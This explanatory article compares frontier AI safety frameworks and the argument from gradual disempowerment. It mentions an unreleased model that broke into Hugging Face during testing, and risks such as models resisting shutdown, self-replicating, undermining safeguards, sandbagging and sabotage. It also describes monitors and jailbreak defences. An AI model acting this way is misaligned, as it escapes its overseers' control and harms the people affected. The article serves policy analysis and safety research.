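# Can the safety and the societal impact of frontier AI models be evaluated separately?

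## How frontier models are graded for risk and what the grades leave out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of late 2026, examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. People use them to write software, do research and run office work, but some of the same skills can do great damage. A model that can find software flaws for a company's engineers to repair can also find them for an intruder. Specialists use the term "dangerous capability" for a skill that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into a power grid or helping a novice make a biological weapon.

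The companies that build frontier models test them for dangerous capabilities and grade the results. If they address the models' effects on jobs, public opinion and the distribution of power at all, they do so separately. People disagree about whether this division makes sense, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the grades measure.

Each company sets out its rules for grading in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for finding and limiting the most severe risks of its models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Three frameworks matter most here. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025)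 dates from April 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

### One model, from threat to release

All three companies build their frameworks from the same few parts. A threat model is an account of how a capability would lead to harm, covering who acts, with what help, and against what target. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard reduces the risk from a capability without removing the capability itself. For example, the model may refuse certain requests, or the company may monitor use, limit access, or guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

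Astra went through every stage in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's threat model for hacking starts from the idea that a model able to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software would let a single attacker reach military and industrial systems, as well as OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company derives two thresholds from this. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human involved. It also reaches "Critical" if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a stated goal.

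OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet that standard.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the testers failed to draw the skill out, so developers try to grade a model at its strongest. Google's testers give it extra computing time and supporting software. They also set "alert thresholds" a little below the real ones, in case a model reaches a real one before the next round of tests. Even so, the first results are often inconclusive. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra and was pausing work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). After more tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical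 for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1. It was the first OpenAI model to get that grade.

The safeguards took shape between those two dates. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the main one, a set of detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token (the fragments of text a model processes) and aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of anything worrying. They add about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two reasons to hurry, the early evidence on Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the platform during testing. Safeguards depend on getting the capability grade right, and nobody was monitoring this model because, as chief scientist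 Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what it could do.

An earlier copy of Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) contains an October 2024 plan with four layers of safeguards against customers who misuse a model. Under the plan, the company first varies access according to who the customer is. Classifiers, smaller models trained to spot dangerous content, then screen requests and answers in real time. A slower set of classifiers examines the answers more closely afterwards. Finally, staff look for new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, and patch them.

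In the last step, the decision, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a release needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI published its findings on Astra in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the release a day later, roughly a month after the pause. The card has chapters on health advice, hallucinations and alignment as well as one on the Preparedness Framework, so a developer's idea of "safety" is already wider than its framework. But OpenAI did not have to estimate at any step what Astra would do to the market for junior programmers, or to the balance between firms that could and could not afford it.

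Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that it uses only internally, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model. For each threat model, the company must state how much risk remains after safeguards, then explain whether the benefits justify the total risk. The result is more a written argument than a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, devotes about sixty pages and eight numbered claims to AI systems that might sabotage high-stakes work, beginning with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

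Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following by itself. GovAI welcomed the transparency of Anthropic's new reports but pointed out that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

Outsiders sometimes disagree with a grade. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold for automated AI research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing days later that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Thresholds also don't determine every release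 decision. Anthropic reserves the right to pause in cases its policy does not cover, and on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

### Three lists of risks, three ideas of severe harm

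| Framework | Risks with thresholds | Harm in scope | Where other concerns go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; novel types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Usage Policy; societal impacts research |
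| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Other safety measures; public policy work |
| Google, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | "Severe harm", without a figure | AI Principles; other responsibility and safety practices |

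A misaligned model is one that does not reliably act on the intentions and values it was meant to have. OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment itself, but it keeps a second list of "Research Categories" that it studies without grading in the same way. Three of the five concern loss of control over a model: acting for long stretches without direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, and undermining the safeguards around it. The fourth is "sandbagging", where a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons, which Google puts on its main list.

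The companies disagree most about hacking. OpenAI delayed its most important model of the year over it, and Google has a threshold for it. Anthropic has no such threshold but addresses the danger in other ways. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, it tightened both its rules for customers and its technical defences to stop people from using its models to break widely used cryptography. Which risks a framework grades and which a company handles by other means is therefore partly a choice, and these three companies have each chosen differently despite facing similar models.

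Even where the lists overlap, the companies use different baselines, so the same model can look like a bigger advance by one company's measure than by another's. All of them worry about biological weapons in the hands of people with modest skills or resources, such as Anthropic's example of someone with an undergraduate science degree, and all ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could do anyway. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with the best AI models of 2023, a baseline that already includes some help from a chatbot.

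OpenAI's definition of harm is the most precise, though it is much clearer about deaths than about economic losses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a million people each lost $60,000 a year for five years because a model took over their work. Their lost wages would total $300 billion, which is in the range OpenAI calls severe. An economist would object that much of that loss is somebody else's gain, in profits or lower prices, and that the net damage is smaller. Still, size alone does not keep unemployment out of the framework. It seems to be excluded mainly by OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, which require, among other things, a harm that people feel at once or that no feasible measure can repair.

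Anthropic has the opposite problem, because its definition of catastrophic risk is much wider than its tests. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and a collapse of the labour market or a seizure of power by a small group might well count as a fundamental destabilization of global systems. Yet its four thresholds concern weapons, sabotage and runaway research, and only the one on research touches on anything political, with a mention of disruptions to the global balance of power. Google defines its thresholds by harm "at severe scale" but never puts a number on it, so a reader cannot tell from the text whether a given economic loss would qualify.

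AI companies cover other concerns in separate policies and research. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that it addresses the others through its Usage Policy and its societal impacts research. Google refers to its AI Principles and to a wider set of responsibility practices. The division is easiest to see in the public policy agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June, which lists frontier model safety under safety and "Workforce and economic transition" under a separate heading on resilience, next to education and deepfakes.

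A usage policy forbids customers from doing certain things, so it does not prevent effects that come from permitted use. Research can describe these effects, but none of the three frameworks sets a threshold for them, such as a level of job loss, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or hold back a release.

### Societal impact and structural harm

Societal impact means the effects, whether good, bad or mixed, of a model's use on work, opinion, institutions and the distribution of power. If a model makes legal advice cheap, the lower price and the resulting drop in lawyers' income are both societal impacts.

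Structural harm is a narrower idea, defined by how the harm comes about. It arises from many actors using AI and responding to one another, rather than from any single misuse or malfunction. In labour displacement, for example, a translation agency replaces half its staff with a frontier model and cuts its prices. Its rivals have to follow or lose their customers, and within a few years most of the translators in the city have left the trade. Refusals and monitoring would not have prevented this, because the model translated well throughout and no one broke a rule.

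Power can become concentrated in the same way, without any supplier planning it. Thousands of firms and government offices each decide, for sensible reasons, to run their work on models from the same two or three suppliers. After a while, those suppliers can raise prices, change terms or cut off customers, who no longer have staff who could do the work without them.

Not every bad societal impact is structural. If a party's campaign uses a model to flood voters with forged recordings, the effect falls on public opinion, but the cause is misuse by an identifiable user. Developers have tools for dealing with misuse, such as closing the user's account, but those tools don't work against structural harm. Structural harm is also the part of societal impact where people disagree most about what a developer should evaluate.

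### Three meanings of "separate"

People who argue about whether safety and societal impact belong in separate evaluations can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean *separate measurement*, the claim that dangerous capability and societal impact can be assessed with different tests and data. The two cases above make this look plausible. OpenAI needs a test network and some computing time to find out whether Astra can break into a hardened system, and it can have an answer before anyone outside the company has used the model. An economist studying what happened to the translators needs payroll records from before and after, and has to wait a few years to get them.

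*Separate causes* is the claim that what produces one kind of harm does not produce or worsen the other. It could be false even if separate measurement is true. For example, an electricity company might replace most of its network engineers with AI agents, which is labour displacement. If hackers then attacked the grid, fewer people would know how to restore it by hand, so the attack would do more damage than it would have before the layoffs. Two teams working separately could measure the hacking skill and the job losses accurately, and both would miss the added damage.

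*Separate decisions* is the claim that a developer can decide on release and safeguards based on the safety assessment alone. Suppose a company has a model with strong hacking skills and restricts it to a hundred large, vetted customers. This may be the right safeguard against misuse, but it also gives those firms an advantage over their competitors. Someone who accepts separate decisions would say that this advantage, even if it is real, is no reason to change the safeguard.

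Google's rule comes close to this view. If a model reaches none of the capability levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and release under its framework, though other company practices may still add restrictions. Anthropic departs from the view a little because its Risk Reports must weigh risks against benefits to the world, which are societal impacts. The company must therefore count some of the good its models do to society when it decides, but its policy has no matching requirement to count the structural harm.

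Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. They might agree that job losses make societies more fragile, and so deny that safety risks and societal harms have separate causes, but still want separate decisions because they think a software company shouldn't decide how much unemployment a country bears. Someone else might think the causes are distinct but want a single decision, because all the consequences follow from the same release. Google also takes a mixed position. It writes in its framework that models able to automate AI research could heighten misuse, misalignment and "structural risks" at the same time, though it doesn't define "structural risks". Google therefore traces structural risk to the same source as the dangers it grades, but its thresholds measure only the capability.

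## The case for evaluating safety and societal impact separately

The fullest written defences of separate evaluation come from the companies that practise it and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies have an interest in limiting what can stop a release, but someone with no stake in the industry could accept most of their reasons.

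### Testing before release

A developer can quickly find out what a model can do before any customer uses it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments, led to the August warning about Astra. Nobody could have measured Astra's effect on programmers' wages in that time.

For some harms, only an early test is useful. The Frontier Model Forum argues that extreme risks typically come with so little warning that developers may have no time to react once the damage starts. Unemployment usually builds up over months, which leaves a government some time to respond. So developers can and must test a model for weapons risks before release, but on this view they can't test its effect on jobs that early and don't need to.

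The timing of evidence only partly separates safety from societal impact. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that the company also has to test systems in the real world, not only in the laboratory. Some facts about safety therefore emerge only after release, while some facts that matter for jobs, such as which office tasks a model can finish, are available before it.

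However, safety tests can resemble the harm in question more closely than tests of societal impact can. A model that breaks into a test network does more or less what an attacker would want it to do. Passing an accountancy test is much further removed from unemployment, which depends on what thousands of employers decide next.

### Tracing a harm to one model

Suppose a man with some training in biology uses a model to help him through laboratory work he could not manage alone, and then releases a pathogen. Investigators can read the conversations and ask whether he would have succeeded without them. The case involves one model, one developer and one decision to release the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues more generally that the risks could largely come from a small number of "go/no-go decisions" at frontier companies, such as whether to start a large training run or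 deploy a model. If that is right, it makes sense to tie evaluations to those decisions.

Unemployment can't be traced to a single model in the same way. When a city's translators lose their work, interest rates, trade, changing tastes and several competing models may all have contributed. If one company had withheld its model, the translation agencies would have bought the next best one. A threshold that stops a single developer would therefore cost that developer a great deal and save hardly any jobs.

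But the same substitution can happen with weapons. If two companies sell models with equal hacking skill and only one of them guards its model well, attackers will go to the other. OpenAI has a clause for this situation that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

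The Frontier Model Forum concedes that measuring risk against what others have already released can lead to "risk creep", in which the total risk rises even though each company adds only a little. Structural harm arises in much the same way. The argument from attribution therefore weakens as other companies catch up with the leader.

It also doesn't address separate causes. In the power-grid example, losing the engineers would worsen a cyberattack whether or not anyone could tell which model had replaced them.

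### What a developer can fix, and what it has a right to decide

A threshold is useful only if crossing it leads to an action that reduces the harm. A developer can counter misuse with refusals, monitoring and limits on access. None of these would have protected the translators, because their employers were using the model as intended.

OpenAI notes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. This is a large part of why companies can accept capability thresholds, since they can block the dangerous use and still sell the model. Job loss, however, is caused by the same capability that customers pay for. The developer can still release the model later, sell less of it or charge more, but each of these also hurts the people who would have benefited. Governments have better tools, including unemployment insurance, retraining, taxes on profits and competition law.

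OpenAI used a version of this argument when it moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that much of the answer has to come from society but denied that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". The same reply applies to jobs, because a slower release might give governments another year to prepare. The argument does show that the work calls for different people, since a team that is good at finding jailbreaks has little to offer on designing unemployment insurance.

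Even a company that could control its model's societal impact might have no right to do so. A developer's economists might forecast that its next model will put 200,000 bookkeepers out of work and halve the cost of bookkeeping for every small business in the country. People will disagree, according to their politics, about whether that is a good trade, and democracies have parliaments to settle such disagreements. A company that withheld the model to protect the bookkeepers would in effect be taxing small businesses for the bookkeepers' benefit, and neither group could vote the company out. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similar view, that social choices should steer AI rather than the wishes of particular companies.

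Weapons are different because almost every country has already made the judgement. The Frontier Model Forum observes that countries generally acknowledge the risks in its members' frameworks and that international law already covers some of them, whereas views of other AI risks may vary between cultures. A developer that refuses to help with a biological weapon is enforcing a rule that nearly every government accepts.

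The argument from legitimacy is incomplete, because releasing a model is also a distributional choice that nobody voted for. Leaving societal impact to elected governments only works if they can act in time and know what is coming, and the developer is usually the one that knows. So the argument supports separate decisions, but it doesn't excuse a company from measuring societal impact. OpenAI doesn't seem to regard the line between safety and societal impact as absolute. In *Our principles*, it anticipates periods of working with governments and others to solve "serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further". By that account, a societal problem can hold up development, as long as the company is not the only one deciding.

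### Keeping the list short

Every category that OpenAI tracks creates ongoing work. Staff have to maintain a threat model, build tests, run them for each covered release, write a report on the capability and, if the model crosses a threshold, write another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group then has to read it all. This is already demanding with three categories, and a group of busy executives would probably skim the material if there were twenty.

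The companies make this argument themselves. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announces "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had narrowed the definitions of its capability levels to identify the critical threats that require its most rigorous governance. The Frontier Model Forum compares this focus on severe risks with national emergency planning. The British government's National Risk Register, for example, reserves its "catastrophic" grade for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds, which does not imply that the government is indifferent to smaller disasters.

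Academics who defend a limited scope for safety are harder to find, and they may draw the boundary differently from the companies. *Risk of What* argues that AI safety should prioritize risks of physical or psychological harm, and warns against stretching the field to cover every undesirable outcome. That scope would exclude most distributional questions, as OpenAI's does, but include psychological harm, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not mention.

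Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reject the boundary altogether. They would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety, and they want people to judge each effort on its merits instead of drawing "arbitrary distinctions". Someone who defends separate evaluations for the sake of focus can accept much of this, because two problems can share a name without having to go through the same committee. But focus is a good reason to leave a subject out of one document only if somebody covers it in another.

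### Five criteria and three harms

OpenAI has turned these considerations into an explicit filter, drawing in part on Meta's framework. It tracks a capability, and so grades every covered model on it, only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
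3. Severe: a plausible threat model ends in deaths, grave injuries or economic damage on the scale that OpenAI calls severe.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of actor.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the harm occurs, people feel it immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

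Three cases show how the filter works. In the first, a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon. In the second, employers replace workers with AI so quickly that millions cannot find comparable jobs. In the third, gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation step by step. The verdicts below are this reference's analysis, not OpenAI's.

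| Criterion | Known biological weapon | Mass labour displacement | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes, though contested |
| Measurable | Yes, by proxy | Doubtful | No |
| Severe | Yes | Yes, counting gross losses | Only through its consequences |
| Net new | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | No | Arguably irremediable |

The biological weapon easily meets the criteria, partly because they fit this kind of threat so well. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with a basic technical background, relative to its 2021 baseline, so the definition already includes the comparison that "net new" requires. The tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. They include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory processes, and check whether the model can use relevant tools, for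 instance to order materials online.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among other developers on a similar threshold, based on how much a model helps non-experts. It also explains that companies do not set a maximum probability of an attack, which would measure the risk directly, because estimates of future risk are too uncertain to apply such a limit reliably. So even in the best case, developers measure a model's skill and infer the danger from it.

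Mass labour displacement meets the criteria better than one might expect. The pathway from AI models to job losses is obvious. Machines displaced workers long before 2021, but no tool available that year could have taken over such varied office work at so low a cost. A test of whether a model can do a bookkeeper's tasks would be easy enough to build, but it probably wouldn't "closely track" job losses, because employers also respond to wages, demand and the law.

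The last criterion is the clearest obstacle. A worker feels a dismissal immediately, but the severe harm in OpenAI's sense is the total harm from dismissals, which accumulates firm by firm. Governments also have ways to remedy it. They may use them badly or too late, but the criterion is strict and requires that no feasible remedy exist.

Gradual disempowerment cannot be instantaneous, so it would have to qualify as irremediable. OpenAI's wording concerns the harm "once realized", so the test is whether people could undo the loss afterwards. A slow process leaves years for correction before that point, but people can also prepare for a pandemic in advance. Citizens normally repair bad outcomes by voting, striking, suing, moving their money or withholding taxes. If they had lost the influence that makes those actions effective, they could not use them to regain it.

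OpenAI has interpreted the criterion broadly before, tracking AI self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk whose harmful consequences are hard to predict. By that standard, gradual disempowerment also meets the criterion, at least if people lose nearly all their power. A partial loss might be reversible, as when a country returns to democracy after a dictatorship.

Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a loss of human influence would count only if people who could no longer defend their interests ended up dead, injured or much poorer. That might not happen, since an economy could grow quickly while people lost influence. OpenAI could include this loss by adding a few words to its definition, but no rewording would provide a way to test models for the risk. Human influence is a property of a society, not of a model, and there is no obvious skill to test, since the model would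 only need to be good at ordinary work. The exclusion of gradual disempowerment therefore rests mainly on the difficulty of measuring it.

### Is measurability a good reason to leave something out?

Critics can say that OpenAI has confused what is easy to test with what matters. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares the framework with a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks that researchers had sorted into 24 categories, and finds that OpenAI's criteria give low priority to 21 of the categories. These include the centralization of power, declining employment quality and the loss of human agency.

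The number is a little misleading as evidence of a bias towards easy tests. Toxic content and unequal performance across groups are also among the 21, even though a tester can easily count toxic or biased answers. They are outside the framework because OpenAI requires a risk to be severe as well as measurable, and they don't meet its definition of severe.

The nuclear case supports the critics better. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. So the difficulty of testing helped move a grave danger off the main list, though hardly anyone would say nuclear weapons matter less than chemical ones.

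Defenders reply that an unmeasurable threshold cannot bind anyone. Suppose OpenAI promised not to release any model that would substantially reduce human influence over society. Critics would say that every new model breaks the promise, while the company's sales staff would say that none does, and no laboratory result could settle the dispute. The promise would sound reassuring, but the company could still release whatever it liked. By contrast, the threshold for hacking led the company to pause work on Astra.

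AI companies' safety commitments are already often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

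The law gives this some practical importance. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices align with California's law and the European Union's code of practice, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A court could perhaps decide whether a company ran the hacking tests it had promised, but it is hard to imagine a court deciding whether a model had "substantially" reduced human influence.

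A measurable threshold does not constrain companies very tightly either. Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's framework requests evaluations but does not require them, since it allows the company's chief executive to bypass them. Precise measurement is also of little use if companies measure the wrong things. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, and slow, unfamiliar harms would probably be among those risks.

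The reply also shows only why gradual disempowerment should not have a threshold that halts releases, not why developers should leave the subject alone. OpenAI already uses its Research Categories to study dangers that it cannot yet measure well. Their current wording covers only capabilities, and disempowerment isn't one, so the work should go under another heading. A company could also write about human influence the way Anthropic writes about sabotage, as an argument without a score.

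OpenAI may soon change the wording anyway. Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building, though version 2 still appeared to be in force in early December. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such a limit would require a way to measure how much control people still have, and none of the tests in version 2 was designed to do that.

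## The case that gradual disempowerment defeats the separation

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no model ever helped an attacker or disobeyed its developer. They think the loss could become permanent, and they would count that as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other decline from which humanity could never recover its potential. They first circulated the argument in January 2025, and CBS News presented it to a general audience in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

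If they are right, a developer could follow its frontier safety framework to the letter and still help to cause such a catastrophe. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI that fills these roles better or more cheaply removes the need.
3. Competition punishes firms and governments that hold back.
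4. Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
5. Past some point, people no longer have the means to reverse the process.

### Why institutions have needed people

People influence institutions openly when they vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add that people also have a less visible influence, because institutions can't run without them. A government that wants more tax revenue has a reason to build schools even if its ministers don't care about children. A factory owner who needs skilled workers has to pay them enough to stay.

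In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. But they add that modern states also look after people because moral and political attitudes have changed since the Enlightenment, and because rich societies can afford help that would have bankrupted poor ones. AI should make societies richer, but its effect on attitudes is hard to predict.

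The word "partly" in the opening step therefore matters a great deal. If conscience and wealth explain most of what governments do for people, losing the incentive would do less damage than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Competition stops people from declining to use AI. Drago and Laine imagine a system that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee, for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. A chief executive who kept the junior staff out of loyalty would lose business to a rival who replaced them. Drago and Laine expect most firms to start by hiring fewer juniors and to lay people off only later, perhaps when a recession gives them a reason. Governments face similar pressure. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind one that let them reinvest the money.

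Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as a build-up of local decisions to hand work over to AI, many of them rational for whoever makes them. The paper also points out that humanity has no central authority that could notice the combined effect and stop it. Gradual disempowerment is thus structural harm on the largest scale, and it resembles the case of the translation agencies that had to follow their cheapest rival.

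### The economy and culture

Workers influence the economy through the work they agree to do and through what they buy with their wages. A town has a bakery because the townspeople have money for bread. If AI takes over most of their work, they have less to spend, and the owner of a data centre may outbid the baker for the building and the electricity. The bakery then closes even though everyone in town would rather keep it. Drago and Laine expect something like this on a large scale, with café chains gradually disappearing while landlords and energy companies earn more than ever.

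People could keep some of this influence without working if they owned shares in the AI companies or received a public income, because businesses would still have to compete for their money. The economic part of the argument therefore depends on who owns AI as well as on what AI can do. It also assumes that new jobs won't replace the old ones, which economists disagree about, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

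Something similar could happen in culture. Until now, a song or political slogan has needed people to write, publish and repeat it, so it had to appeal to some of them. When models write the material and software chooses who sees it, an idea can spread because it exploits human weaknesses or suits the software, even if people would not want it on reflection.

The argument applies less well to culture than to the economy, because AI doesn't remove the need for an audience. A model can replace a newspaper columnist, but advertisers and politicians will want human readers for as long as people have money and votes. Human influence over culture therefore seems to depend on people keeping their economic and political influence.

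*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first instead, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. But the work it cites for this is from 2014, so it cannot cover the effects social media has had since.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

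A hypothetical government collects $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. Over twenty years, AI takes over most work. The government's revenue doubles because AI companies are so profitable, but taxes on wages shrink to $20 billion, a tenth of the total.

The finance minister is considering two projects, each costing $3 billion a year. Better schools and training would raise wages by 10%. New power stations for data centres would raise AI companies' profits by 5%. The numbers are invented, and tax receipts in this example rise in proportion to wages and profits.

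| Billions of dollars a year | Before | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 20 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 10 | 140 |
| Other revenue | 30 | 40 |
| Schools: extra revenue minus cost | +3 | −1 |
| Power stations: extra revenue minus cost | −2.5 | +4 |

At the start, even a minister who cared only about revenue would build the schools. Twenty years later, the government is twice as rich and could easily afford the schools, but the same minister would build the power stations instead because the government no longer profits from the schools.

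Citizens also lose bargaining power. At the start, a month-long general strike would cost the treasury $5 billion in wage taxes, or 5% of its yearly revenue. Twenty years later, it would cost about $1.7 billion, or less than 1%.

However, a minister who neglected the schools might still lose the next election. Retired people pay little tax on wages, and many democracies treat them generously because they vote. So a fall in taxes on wages doesn't disempower anyone by itself, at least where elections work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore also depends on votes losing their force. They argue that AI can weaken voting as well as less overt forms of influence, and that economic power shapes both political decisions and the stories people tell about their society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the end point they describe as a state that AI runs effectively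 but without working channels for democratic participation.

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from its citizens' work. The "resource curse" is their term for the poverty and slow growth that often come with this. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the same problem with AI in place of oil. Once powerful actors get their income from AI, they lose their incentive to invest in people.

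The imaginary government ends up getting 70% of its revenue from AI companies. By comparison, according to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. Drago and Laine suggest watching for budgets that become more like those of resource-rich countries than like the OECD average.

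Their own figures show that this would be a poor warning sign on its own. Norway and the Congo depend on resources to a similar degree, but Norway has some of the world's best public services, while nearly three quarters of the Congo's people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Even autocracies differ in how well their people live. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and each country's autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a separate paper that proposes a tax on the tokens AI models process, overlooks such differences when it describes most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia as living in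 abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog think the two governments behaved differently because rulers spend on their people when they believe staying in power depends on it. If so, income from AI would be most dangerous where rulers had nothing to fear from the public. Oil doesn't remove that fear completely, because a ruler still needs officials and soldiers, and the soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Drago and Laine argue that AI and robots could replace both, and that this could happen even if nobody was planning to seize power. They add that rentier states have a reason to develop other industries because oil, unlike AI, eventually runs out.

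### How the losses could reinforce one another and last

The imaginary country also illustrates how people's loss of influence in the economy can reduce their influence in politics, which can then weaken their economic position further. Suppose its parliament considers a law that would require a human official to make every decision about loans, benefits and hiring. The law would protect jobs but cut AI companies' profits by 5%. At the start, this would cost the treasury $0.5 billion, less than 1% of the $60 billion it collects from wages. Twenty years later, it would cost $7 billion, more than a third of what the treasury would then collect from wages.

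Parliament therefore rejects the law, and more firms automate. Revenue from wage taxes then falls further, which makes the law look even more expensive the following year. The AI companies can also spend some of their growing profits on persuading voters that such laws are backward. Voters may then stop asking for them, so culture becomes part of the same feedback loop.

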